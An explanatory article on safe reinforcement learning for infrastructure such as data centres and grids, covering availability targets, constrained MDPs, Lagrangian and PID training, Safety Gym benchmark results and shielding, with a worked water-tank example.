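# Safe reinforcement learning for infrastructure that must run without interruption

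## Continuous service and learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns which actions to take from measured rewards, either by trial and error or from records of past control. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the program must respect. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe its goal as earning the highest cumulative reward while satisfying the safety constraints, both during training and in use. Engineers have tried the method on power grids, cooling plants, chemical works and computer networks, where each decision affects the next and good rules are hard to write by hand. People expect these systems to run without a break, so a program that learns from its mistakes can make very few of them.

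### Availability and redundancy

Operators limit outages by setting a target for availability, the fraction of time a service works. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a target of 99.999 percent allows 0.00001 × 525,600 minutes of outage a year, or a little over five. The figures below come from Google's *Availability Table* and assume no planned downtime.

| Availability | Permitted outage per year | Per month | Per day |
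|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes | 1.44 minutes |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 4.32 minutes | 8.64 seconds |
| 99.999% | 5.26 minutes | 25.9 seconds | 0.87 seconds |

When a service can partly fail, Google prefers to measure the share of operations that failed, because the length of an outage is not very informative if half the users never noticed it.

Data-centre operators call the last row "five nines", and Bloomberg Government's *KKR, GIP Data Center Ambitions Face Setback in CyrusOne Outage* (2025) describes them as fixated on it. The article followed a failure in November 2025 at CyrusOne's data centre in Aurora, Illinois, which houses the markets of the derivatives exchange CME Group. The cooling failed and trading stopped for about ten hours. Five nines allows that much downtime over 114 years. A year with one such outage and no other downtime has 99.89 percent availability,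 which is below three nines (99.9 percent).

Engineers reach high availability mainly through redundancy, which means installing more equipment than the load requires. If a hall needs N chillers, an "N+1" design has one spare and an "N+2" design has two. If failures are independent, two power feeds that each work 99 percent of the time are both down for 0.01 × 0.01 of it, so together they supply power 99.99 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't hold when failures share a cause. The Aurora cooling had two spares, according to the headline of de Wet (2025), *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*. CyrusOne said it was overloaded because staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, as reported in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Spare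 machines give little protection against a wrong instruction that applies to all of them. A learned controller that sets the water temperature for a whole plant carries the same risk, because one bad command from it reaches every redundant machine at once.

A backup also has to be usable in the time available. CME had a second site in the New York area but decided against the complex procedure for moving to it, and the first repairs at Aurora made matters worse, according to a confidential report that Carrier Management (2025) describes.

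Human control, the standard for a learned controller to match, is also fallible. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, in which 92 percent of respondents named human error as at least a minor contributor to their outages. The answers are anonymous and depend on what each respondent counts as an error, but the share is too large to dismiss on those grounds. Industry executives blamed the Aurora failure partly on a lack of basic automatic temperature controls, so more automation might well have prevented it.

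### Why some systems cannot stop when in doubt

A lift or a factory robot can easily respond to uncertainty by halting, but a power grid cannot. Generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, and a controller that disconnects lines or power stations out of caution can overload the ones that remain. In a chemical reactor, a reaction that gives off heat may continue after the feed valve has closed, so the cooling has to keep running. Data centres also need continuous cooling, because servers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat. Stopping the cooling soon endangers the servers, while stopping the servers ends the service. The densest equipment leaves little margin, and Robb (2026), in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*, notes that even a brief interruption of cooling can force racks of graphics processors to slow down or shut off.

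Restarting also takes time. Donnellan and colleagues point out that a short loss of power may lead to a long recovery while systems restart, data resynchronise and technicians replace damaged parts. When an Amazon cloud data centre overheated in May 2026, the company moved most services' traffic to other sites designed to run independently. According to CNA's *Amazon reports cloud outage at North Virginia data center*, Amazon needed more cooling capacity before it could safely restore the remaining systems. Because a one-minute stop can lead to hours of downtime, it makes more sense to set a limit on the number of outages than on their total minutes. At 99.999% availability, a single half-hour interruption uses up nearly six years' allowance.

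### The layers of a control system

Industrial plants divide control among layers that work at different speeds. The protective layer consists of interlocks, devices that force a fixed action when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. For example, an interlock may shut a fuel valve when pressure rises too high or open a circuit breaker when current does. Engineers keep interlocks simple and separate from the ordinary control system so that a fault in the more complex parts of that system cannot disable them.

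Ordinary operation depends on fast feedback loops, each of which holds one quantity at a target value, its setpoint. Most of them are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which compare the measurement with the setpoint and adjust a valve or fan according to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that a PID controller's performance depends on tuning, which is difficult when the process itself changes over time. Some researchers use reinforcement learning to do the tuning.

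A supervisory layer above the loops adjusts their setpoints every few minutes or hours in response to the weather, electricity prices and demand. Most learned controllers in working plants operate in this layer. This arrangement is attractive because the controller only sets a target, such as a water temperature of 9 °C, and familiar equipment works to meet it. If engineers also limit the range of setpoints the loops accept, they limit the damage that a single absurd setpoint can do.

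That bound is weaker than it looks, because an interlock protects equipment and people and may interrupt the service to do so. If a badly chosen setpoint trips a chiller, the chiller is undamaged, but the hall it was cooling heats up.

### A server hall as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning requires the control task to be written in a standard mathematical form, the Markov decision process. For example, a server hall might have a supervisory controller that acts every five minutes.

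- The state s describes the hall at that moment: air temperatures at the racks, the computing load, the weather outside, which chillers are running.
- The action a is what the controller can set, here the temperature of the chilled water and the speed of the tower fans.
- The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. Colder water might bring a warm rack back to normal within one step nine times out of ten and leave it warm the tenth time, because of some disturbance.
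- The reward r(s, a) is a number that measures how well the step went, for instance the electricity used by the cooling plant with a minus sign in front.
- The policy π(a | s) is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over several actions.

The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. E is the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability, and the discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The choice of γ affects safety. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, an outage a day from now has a weight of 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 0.055, roughly one eighteenth the weight of an outage now.

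"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A thermometer reading alone is not a Markov state, because the water in the pipes stores heat from earlier. Bloor and colleagues describe a study of a polymerisation reactor in which the researchers added past measurements to the state to cope with such delays.

The learner does not know P at the outset, so it has to try actions to find out what they do, and this exploration puts service at risk. Chillers work less when the water is warmer, so the cheapest setting may be close to the warmest that the servers tolerate, and a learner without other information finds that limit by approaching it. As an invented example, suppose a controller makes a decision every five minutes, or 105,120 a year. It experiments on one decision in a hundred, and one experiment in a thousand ends in a half-hour outage. That makes about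 one outage and 32 minutes of lost service a year, which is acceptable for a target of 99.99% availability but six times what 99.999% allows. Delay adds to the risk because the hall warms over several steps, and the learner may have raised the water temperature three more times before the thermometers show a problem.

Training in a simulator or on recorded data moves many of the trials off the plant. Bloor and colleagues report a two-stage method for bioprocesses that first trains a policy on an approximate model and then lets it adapt to the real process dynamics. The second stage is needed to the extent that the model is wrong, and it brings back the problem of exploring on a running plant.

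### Model predictive control

Model predictive control is the established alternative for plants with a good mathematical model. The controller measures the state and uses the model to forecast, say, the next hour under many possible sequences of setpoints. It selects the cheapest sequence whose predicted temperatures stay within the limits. It carries out only the first action, then measures again five minutes later and repeats the calculation, which corrects part of the error in the previous forecast.

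Model predictive control includes the limits directly in its calculation, and an engineer can inspect both the limits and the model. How well it protects the plant depends on the accuracy of its forecast. Bloor and colleagues separate uncertainty within a model, where the equations hold but the disturbances are unknown, from structural uncertainty, where the equations may not describe the plant. A margin can allow for unknown disturbances, but it is much harder to choose one for an effect missing from the equations. Model predictive control also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which becomes slow with on/off decisions or strongly nonlinear equations, and the model takes time and money to build.

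Reinforcement learning does most of its computing in advance and can work without explicit equations. But its standard forms do not ensure that the controlled system is stable or settles exactly on its setpoint, and process engineers expect both. Bloor and some of his co-workers have combined reinforcement learning with predictive control. A learned policy sets an economic schedule, and a lower-level predictive controller follows it within the constraints.

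### What "safe" can mean

A claim that a learned controller is safe may concern its actions or the states that result from them. Limits on actions are easy to enforce. If a valve must not open beyond 80 percent, one line of code can reduce any larger request to 80. Enforcing limits on states is hard because a permitted action may lead to a forbidden temperature half an hour later. The plant has to stay in the safe set, meaning the states from which some available sequence of actions can keep it within its limits indefinitely. A data hall can be at an acceptable temperature and already be outside the safe set if the load is rising faster than the remaining chillers can start.

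Claims also differ widely in how often the limit has to hold. The most common formulation in research is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the expected total of some cost below a budget. Suppose the cost is 1 for every five-minute step in which a rack is too hot, and the budget is an average of one such step a day. A controller could meet this budget exactly by running without fault for 99 days and then overheating the hall for 100 steps, or eight hours and twenty minutes, on the hundredth day. Bloor and colleagues remark in a footnote that limits of this kind are "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". Another option is to limit a measure of the worst cases, such as the average cost in the worst 5 percent, which comes closer to what a grid operator fears.

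A limit that holds with high probability is stronger, but how strict it is depends on the period it covers. With a decision every five minutes, a 99.9 percent chance of staying within limits at each step still allows about 105 bad steps a year. If each bad step caused an outage of exactly five minutes, 99.999 percent availability would require a failure probability of 0.00001 per step. Real outages last longer, so the probability would have to be even lower. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe a limit on the probability that failure ever occurs, which covers the whole run. They point out that the usual way of computing this probability applies discounting, so late failures count for less.

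The strictest safety constraints allow no violation at any step. Kushwaha and colleagues put voltage limits on a grid and pressure limits in a chemical plant in this category, because a single breach can destroy equipment. Learning algorithms seldom meet such constraints on their own, so designers usually add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary.

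It also matters whether the limit applies during training or only afterward. A policy that respects every limit after training may have broken them thousands of times while learning. Those violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a live plant the training period is part of the service, and its outages count against the same 5.26 minutes of allowed downtime.

### Why a penalty in the reward is not a limit

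The simplest way to discourage outages is to subtract a large number from the reward whenever one occurs. Suppose that warmer water saves $2,000 a day but brings a daily outage risk of one in a thousand. The designer sets the penalty at $1 million, a realistic sum given that one in five operators in Uptime's survey put the cost of their latest impactful outage above that. The expected penalty is then $1,000 a day, which is less than the saving, so the policy with the highest return uses the warmer water. Even if the learning works correctly, that policy will cause an outage about every three years. A penalty of $3 million raises the expected penalty to $3,000 a day and reverses the choice, but warmer water gives the higher return again on a day when expensive electricity raises the saving to $4,000.

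To deter a risky action, the penalty for an outage has to exceed the action's saving divided by the probability of an outage. Nobody knows that probability beforehand, and the learner may not discover it from experience. If the risk is one in a thousand per day, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 days of experience will contain no outage. Such a record gives the learner no basis for estimating the risk as above zero, however large the penalty. If an outage does occur, the learner receives the penalty only after the service has failed.

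Kushwaha and colleagues note that penalty weights need tuning and do not guarantee that a policy meets its constraints. Under certain mathematical conditions, there is a weight at which the best penalised policy also solves the constrained problem, and constrained training methods adjust the weight towards it as violations accumulate. But the constraints in that problem limit only averages, so a policy that lets a hall overheat every hundredth day can still satisfy them. Penalising large valve openings has the same weakness as penalising outages, and a line of code would rule those openings out.

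### Safety without service

A controller that switches off every server in a hall whenever it is uncertain is guaranteed to satisfy the temperature limit at every step, both during training and afterwards, but its availability is close to zero. If the reward is electricity saved, this controller may even be optimal, because a hall uses the least electricity when it is off.

Milder versions of this conflict occur in practice. Donnellan and colleagues found that the share of data-centre outages due to fire-suppression systems had risen by six percentage points in a year, though their sample was small (96 answers). They suggest accidental activation as one reason for the rise. They consider early smoke detection combined with water sprinklers the most effective protection against battery fires, but say it may cause more preventive outages than some other systems.

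Continuous service therefore needs its own limit, for example on the number of steps without service, alongside the limit on steps that are too hot. Someone has to decide in advance which limit takes priority when the two conflict. The operator can often avoid this choice by handing the plant to a fallback controller, a trusted set of ordinary rules that keeps the service running at a higher energy bill. The handover has to come early enough for the fallback controller to prevent overheating. If it needs fifteen minutes to start another chiller, it must take over at least fifteen minutes before the hall would overheat.

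## Limits written into the training goal: the Safety Gym experiments

A constrained Markov decision process gives the controller two signals at each step: the reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). In the simplest case the cost is 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy is J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], which is the expected return with costs in place of rewards. The training goal is then to

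maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a budget that the designer chooses. A problem may have several costs, each with its own budget. Kushwaha and colleagues credit this form to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Altman showed that when the states and actions are finite, one of the best policies is a fixed rule that does not change over time, although the rule may have to choose at random.

For example, suppose a server hall has two water settings. Cold water never overheats a rack. Warm water saves money but overheats a rack in 50 of every 1,000 steps, regardless of what happened earlier, and the limit, d, is 25 such steps per 1,000. The best policy chooses warm water at random half the time, which brings the average up to the limit. The best policy generally reaches the limit when unsafe steps bring in reward, so a well-trained controller's long-run rate of unsafe steps is likely to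 be close to d.

If engineers know the transition probabilities and the number of states is moderate, they can find this policy exactly by linear programming. The unknowns are the shares of time the policy spends taking each action in each state, with time discounted like the rewards. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of those shares. Larger problems, or problems with unknown dynamics, require learning.

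### Turning the budget into a price

The most common learning method replaces the cost limit with a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost. It uses the function L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0.

1. Hold λ fixed. The term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L means maximising the expected total of r − λc. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty.
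2. Let g(λ) be that maximum. A policy within its budget has J_C − d ≤ 0, so its value of L is at least its return J. It follows that g(λ) is never lower than the best return available within the budget.
3. Look for the λ that makes g as small as possible. Under certain mathematical conditions the minimum equals the best return within the budget.
4. The slope of g is d − J_C. To move downhill, training changes λ in the opposite direction, in steps of size η, and never lets it fall below zero: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

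Suppose the latest episodes had an average cost of 45, the budget is 25 and η is 0.05. Then λ rises by 0.05 × 20 = 1. If λ was 2, it is now 3, and each unsafe step subtracts three units from the reward instead of two. If the average cost then drops to 15, λ falls by 0.5.

### Overshoot and oscillation

Training usually exceeds the cost limit d before λ reaches a suitable value. When λ starts at zero, it cannot rise until the cost has passed d, so the policy first learns the rewarding but unsafe behaviour and then has to unlearn it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that proofs of convergence assume λ changes more slowly than the policy. This implies that the policy may exceed the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

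The cost also tends to swing above and below the limit. Suppose that it is 45, 45, 35, 25 and 15 at five successive updates. With the numbers above, λ rises by 1, 1 and 0.5, stays the same, and then falls by 0.5. λ peaks when the cost is already back at the limit, so it pushes the cost well below it. Then λ shrinks until the agent again gains more from unsafe shortcuts than it loses to the penalty, and the cost climbs back over the limit. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar fault in control engineering. Since λ is a running sum of past violations, it behaves like a PID controller with only an integral term.

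Their remedy is to add the other two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the present excess J_C − d, I is the running sum of Δ, which never goes below zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer tunes the three K values. The proportional term disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit, which damps the swings. The derivative term can act before any violation. If the limit is 25 and the cost has just risen from 10 to 20, then with K_P = 0.1, K_D = 0.2 and I = 0 the Lagrange multiplier is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.5, while the older rule would still set it at zero.

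Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried with the older rule. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the oscillations while rewards stayed good, and the derivative term removed the overshoot. Raising η also suppressed the oscillations, but the Lagrange multiplier then jumped between extremes and the policy earned less reward. The controller's settings also depend on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on training as dividing the settings by ten, although Stooke and colleagues could correct for this by rescaling the updates.

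However, *Saute RL* (2022), which introduces a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after much tuning.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017. It is designed to keep the policy's cost close to the budget after every update, including early in training. CPO limits how much one update may change the policy's action probabilities, and the policies within that limit form the "trust region". It uses recent experience to estimate the reward and cost of these policies, then selects the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget d. If no policy qualifies, it takes a step that reduces the cost. CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, so it avoids the overshoot that a running sum can cause.

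Its guarantee comes from a bound on how far the costs of two similar policies can differ. If the current policy is within its budget, the next one satisfies

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for a single step. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the extra term is about 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound excludes no possible total here. Reducing the extra term to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make training extremely slow. The bound describes the worst case, and actual violations may be far smaller, but only experiments can show how much smaller. A working program also estimates the costs from samples and approximates the trust-region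 problem, which adds errors that the bound doesn't include.

### The Safety Gym results

OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, described in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), gave researchers a common set of 18 simulated tasks with constraints. The tasks combine three robots (a simple point, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. The robot incurs a cost of 1 in any step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard area or pressing the wrong button. The layout changes at random in each episode, so a policy cannot memorise a safe route.

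Users of the suite choose the budget themselves. Stooke and colleagues, for example, set it at 25 for one of the point robot's tasks, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and as high as 200 for Doggo.

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, two standard learning algorithms that ignore the cost, along with CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The figures below are averages over all 18 tasks, with three training runs per task, scaled so that PPO scores 1.

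| Method | Reward | Cost above the budget | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed almost all of the excess cost by the end of training, but they earned 70 to 76 percent less reward than their unconstrained versions. CPO kept most of the reward but also more than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks its budget below every policy that keeps it, and by that rule CPO did badly. They call the result surprising, and it carries some extra weight because one of them, Achiam, was also the first author of the CPO paper. CPO's approximations are a likely cause, though its bound would permit large violations even without them.

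The last column counts every unsafe step since training began. Ray and colleagues prefer this measure because it corresponds directly to the harm done, though they concede that a run with large swings can have the same rate as a steady one. Over all of training, the Lagrangian methods still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO, though some of these were within the budget.

### Industrial planning problems

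Many later benchmarks kept to robots. *GUARD* (2023), for instance, builds directly on Safety Gym. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead turns nine industrial planning and control problems into training environments. In one, the controller decides which power stations run and how much each produces. Others involve running batteries on a small grid, scheduling maintenance for compressors, blending liquids to a specification and scheduling batches in a chemical plant.

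Ramanujam and colleagues ran eight constrained learning algorithms with a violation budget of 25. Most of the problems contained no randomness, so a commercial optimisation program could calculate the highest reward possible without violating any constraint. They counted a problem as reasonably solved if an algorithm came within 35 percent of that reward and kept its violations below the budget.

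At least one algorithm met this standard in five of the eight case studies, but none did in the blending problem or in two versions of batch scheduling. TRPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable, meeting the budget in five cases, followed by CPO with four. The one PID Lagrangian method met it in one case, and its ordinary Lagrangian counterpart in two. This comparison is too small to show whether PID control helps, but it doesn't support the idea that the robot results carry over to industry.

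The unsolved problems were fairly small. One batch-scheduling case had three tasks, three pieces of equipment and thirty time periods. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures largely to on/off decisions and to constraints that link one period with the next. A slightly larger batch may use up material that a later task needs, so a small change in the action can make the schedule infeasible. The algorithms improve a policy in small steps, estimating each time which direction is better, and these abrupt changes from feasible to infeasible make the estimates unreliable.

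In the power-station problem, a schedule can stay within the budget and still break the generators' limits. The problem covers 24 hourly steps, so a budget of 25 permits an average of more than one unit of violation an hour. In the battery problem, the costs of two algorithms differed between training and evaluation by more than 100 units, or four times the budget, so an operator could not rely on the cost recorded at the end of training.

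The optimisation program satisfied every constraint, but it was given a complete model and the future demand. Learning is more useful where this information is missing. Ramanujam and colleagues left out most of the uncertainty because the algorithms already had trouble without it.

### What an average budget means for uptime

A budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 allows a breach in 2.5 percent of steps. A supervisory controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year, so it can breach its limit in 2,628 of them, or for 219 hours, and stay within the budget. If the service failed during each breach, availability would be 97.5 percent, and the permitted downtime would be 2,500 times what a 99.999 percent availability target allows.

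A breach does not necessarily cause an outage, because a rack that is one degree too warm usually keeps running, and a designer can set the limit well below the dangerous temperature. But the cost is 1 per step whether the rack is one degree too warm or fifteen. The breaches may also happen close together, as in the hall that overheated every hundredth day.

The *Saute RL* experiments show how much costs can vary between episodes. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 16.65 per episode, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. CPO had nearly the same average, and its worst one percent of episodes had costs of at least 73.

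Reducing the budget far enough to correct this would leave the algorithm with almost nothing to learn from. If every breach meant an outage, five nines would require d = 0.01 per 1,000 steps, or about one unsafe step a year. Suppose a policy breaches its limit five times as often as this budget permits, and the breaches are independent. Ten episodes of 1,000 steps would still contain no breach about 60 percent of the time, and after each batch without a breach the update would lower λ.

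### Stricter constraints

Defenders of the constrained approach can reply that the average budget is only its simplest version. Setting d = 0 requires unsafe steps to have probability zero, because costs are never negative and so cannot cancel out. This is what a plant needs, but it works badly with the Lagrangian update. J_C − d is then never negative, so λ rises with each violation and never falls. If a chiller failure on the hottest day makes some overheating unavoidable, no policy meets the budget and λ grows without limit.

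A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode, for example by requiring that no more than 1 percent of episodes exceed 25 unsafe steps. This addresses the car task, where the number of unsafe steps varies widely between episodes. The controller that acts every five minutes completes about 105 episodes of 1,000 steps a year, so it could still have about one bad episode a year, with no limit on how bad that episode is.

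State augmentation adds the remaining budget to the state that the policy observes. Each unsafe step reduces the budget, and training penalises the policy heavily once the budget is negative. The policy can therefore act more cautiously when little of the budget is left. *Saute RL* uses this method, and its average cost in the car task was 0.22, with no cost at all in at least 99 percent of episodes. It received only about 5 percent less reward than unconstrained training. This is much better than the Lagrangian results, but a few episodes were still bad. If at most 1 percent of episodes had any cost, those episodes must have averaged at least 22.

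Ray and colleagues also defend separate costs because a designer may be able to reuse them when the reward changes. A rule against striking a person applies whatever job a robot is doing. In a server hall, the temperature limit likewise stays the same when the electricity tariff changes. Critics object that someone still has to define the cost correctly, and that a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues accept that costs need careful design, and suggest that methods for learning rewards from human judgments could also work for costs.

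### Two results from 2026

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, address the shortage of feedback when violations are rare. They train a network to estimate risk as a number between 0 and 1. The exact value is zero only in states from which the current policy will never break a limit. For each update, the method computes the direction that raises the reward fastest and the one that lowers the risk fastest. When the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and follows a weighted sum of what remains. Hao and colleagues prove that such an update raises the return and lowers the risk, provided the directions are exact and the step is small enough.

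On four simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, the method's violation rate per episode was between 0.3 and 4.9 percent, depending on the task. The rates for CPO ranged from 4.8 to 50 percent, and those for PPO-Lagrangian from 3.3 to 48 percent. Despite this large improvement, at 105 episodes a year the new rates would still mean anything from one episode with a violation every three years to five a year. The proof also gives only a limited guarantee, because real training estimates the directions from samples, and a risk that falls at every update may still be too high.

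In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) argue that many physical limits are not budgets of permitted violations. Their method treats each violation as a chance that the run ends. A step with cost c has a survival probability of e^(−kc), where k sets the severity, and the method weights later rewards by the probability of having survived so far. With k = 0.1, after 25 unsafe steps of cost 1 each, a policy's next reward counts for only 8 percent of its normal value. The constraint requires the probability of surviving to a random end time to stay above a chosen level.

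This removes the incentive to use up an allowance. But with γ = 0.99, the random period averages 99 steps, or a little over eight hours for a five-minute controller, so a high survival probability is weak evidence that infrastructure would stay safe for a whole year. Milosevic and colleagues state that the method gives no hard guarantee for individual actions. They also show that the survival probability can stay the same while the total cost grows without limit.

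### Combining a budget with a safety filter

A safety filter, rather than the budget, can enforce the hard limits, and training can then use the filter's corrections as the cost. In a simple version of this, SafeOR-Gym's batch-scheduling environments reduce any batch that the available material or equipment cannot support and add a cost in proportion to the reduction. A policy trained this way learns to propose actions that need little correction, and an average budget is a reasonable limit on how often the filter intervenes.

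The combination depends on how the filter chooses a replacement action. Some filters substitute the nearest action that they predict to be safe, and Ray and colleagues warn that such methods can be sensitive to how the designer scales the actions. If one action changes a water temperature and another a fan speed, the units affect which of them the filter alters. The filter also needs a way to identify safe actions before the plant carries them out. A shield does this using a model of the plant, which engineers analyse before the controller starts work.

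## Blocking unsafe actions in advance: a shield for a water tank

A shield limits every action the learner takes, including the first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to reinforcement learning and illustrated it with a hot-water tank.

The tank holds 100 litres. A valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when it is open and nothing when it is closed, and users draw off between 0 and 1 litre a second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level. Nobody knows exactly how, so the learner has to find out which levels keep energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The controller makes one decision a second.

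The lower limit protects the service. Without it, the shield would allow the valve to stay closed forever, much as a temperature limit alone would allow the servers to be switched off.

### The rule and the model

Engineers write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "if". G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The rule for the tank is:

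- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)
- G(if open and X closed, then XX closed and XXX closed)
- G(if closed and X open, then XX open and XXX open)

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, the second line requires it to stay closed for the two steps after that, three in all. The third line is the same rule for opening.

Shields can enforce only safety specifications, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps and can't be undone. For example, if the tank overflows at step 500, the rule that it must never overflow has been broken, whatever happens later. A shield can't enforce the rule "the tank will be full at some point", because no finite record can prove it false when the tank could still fill later.

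A shield also needs a model of what the plant might do, but the model can be coarse. For the tank, the ranges of inflow and outflow are enough. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres a step when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre a step when it is closed. The model contains no probabilities, and it leaves out the heater because the heater doesn't affect whether the tank overflows.

### Finding the safe set with a game

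The computer treats control as a game between the environment and the controller. At each step, the environment picks any inflow and outflow within the ranges, and the controller sets the valve. The environment wins if the rule is ever broken. The safe set consists of the states from which the controller can always keep the rule from being broken.

A state has to record the water level, the position of the valve and how long the valve has been there. In whole litres there are 99 permitted levels. The valve may be open or closed, and may have been so for one step, two steps or at least three, which makes six conditions and 594 states. The safe set can be worked out by hand:

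1. Start with all 594 states.
2. Remove each state in which every valve setting either breaks the rule or might lead out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat until a round removes nothing.

The first round removes six states. In one of them, the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has been open for two steps. The valve must stay open for a third step, and the level may reach 100. The second round removes three more states, including the one with 96 litres and the valve open for one step, because the next step might lead to the state just described. The third round removes nothing, so 585 states remain.

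| Valve | Steps held | Safe levels (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 1–95 |
| Open | 2 | 1–97 |
| Open | 3 or more | 1–99 |
| Closed | 1 | 3–99 |
| Closed | 2 | 2–99 |
| Closed | 3 or more | 1–99 |

The shield permits a valve setting only if the tank will stay within this table whatever the environment does. Opening the valve may add 6 litres before it can close again. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it can reach 100, which is not, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank may lose 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield permits closing only at 4 litres or more.

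A filter that looked only one step ahead would let the valve open at 97 litres, since one step adds at most 2 litres. The tank might then hold 99 litres while the valve has to stay open for two more steps. Closing it would break the wear rule, and leaving it open could flood the tank. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who accelerates towards a green light, which is safe at that moment but may leave too little room to stop when the light turns red.

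The calculation can also show that a plant has no safe controller. If the valve had to hold each position for 50 steps, opening it when the tank held 1 litre might add 100 litres, while leaving it closed might empty the tank. The calculation would eventually remove every state from the set, and the engineers would learn before building anything that they needed a larger tank or a faster valve.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

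Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield acts before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. With the valve closed and 95 litres in the tank, the list contains only "closed". A post-posed shield acts after the learner, leaving safe choices unchanged and replacing unsafe ones. This version also works with a finished policy that engineers cannot or do not want to modify.

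When the shield replaces an action, the designer must decide how to reward the learner for the action it proposed. Suppose the learner proposes "open" at 95 litres, the shield substitutes "closed", and the tank uses little energy in that step. The designer can penalize the learner for proposing "open", or credit "open" with the reward that "closed" earned. Neither option ensures that the final policy avoids unsafe proposals, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

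The learner can also rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. This interferes less with the learner's choices and lets it update its estimates for several actions at once.

A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on any ordinary Markov decision process will also converge with a shield, because the plant and the shield together form another Markov decision process. The proof requires the learner to observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open. When the shield has to choose a replacement action itself, it must also do so by a fixed rule.

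### Effects on learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of simulation. In the water tank simulation, they compared two standard learning algorithms with and without a post-posed shield. The shield took less than a second to compute. All versions found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

In a driving task, a car had to circle a block without hitting the walls. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations of these two rules without changing the learner's performance.

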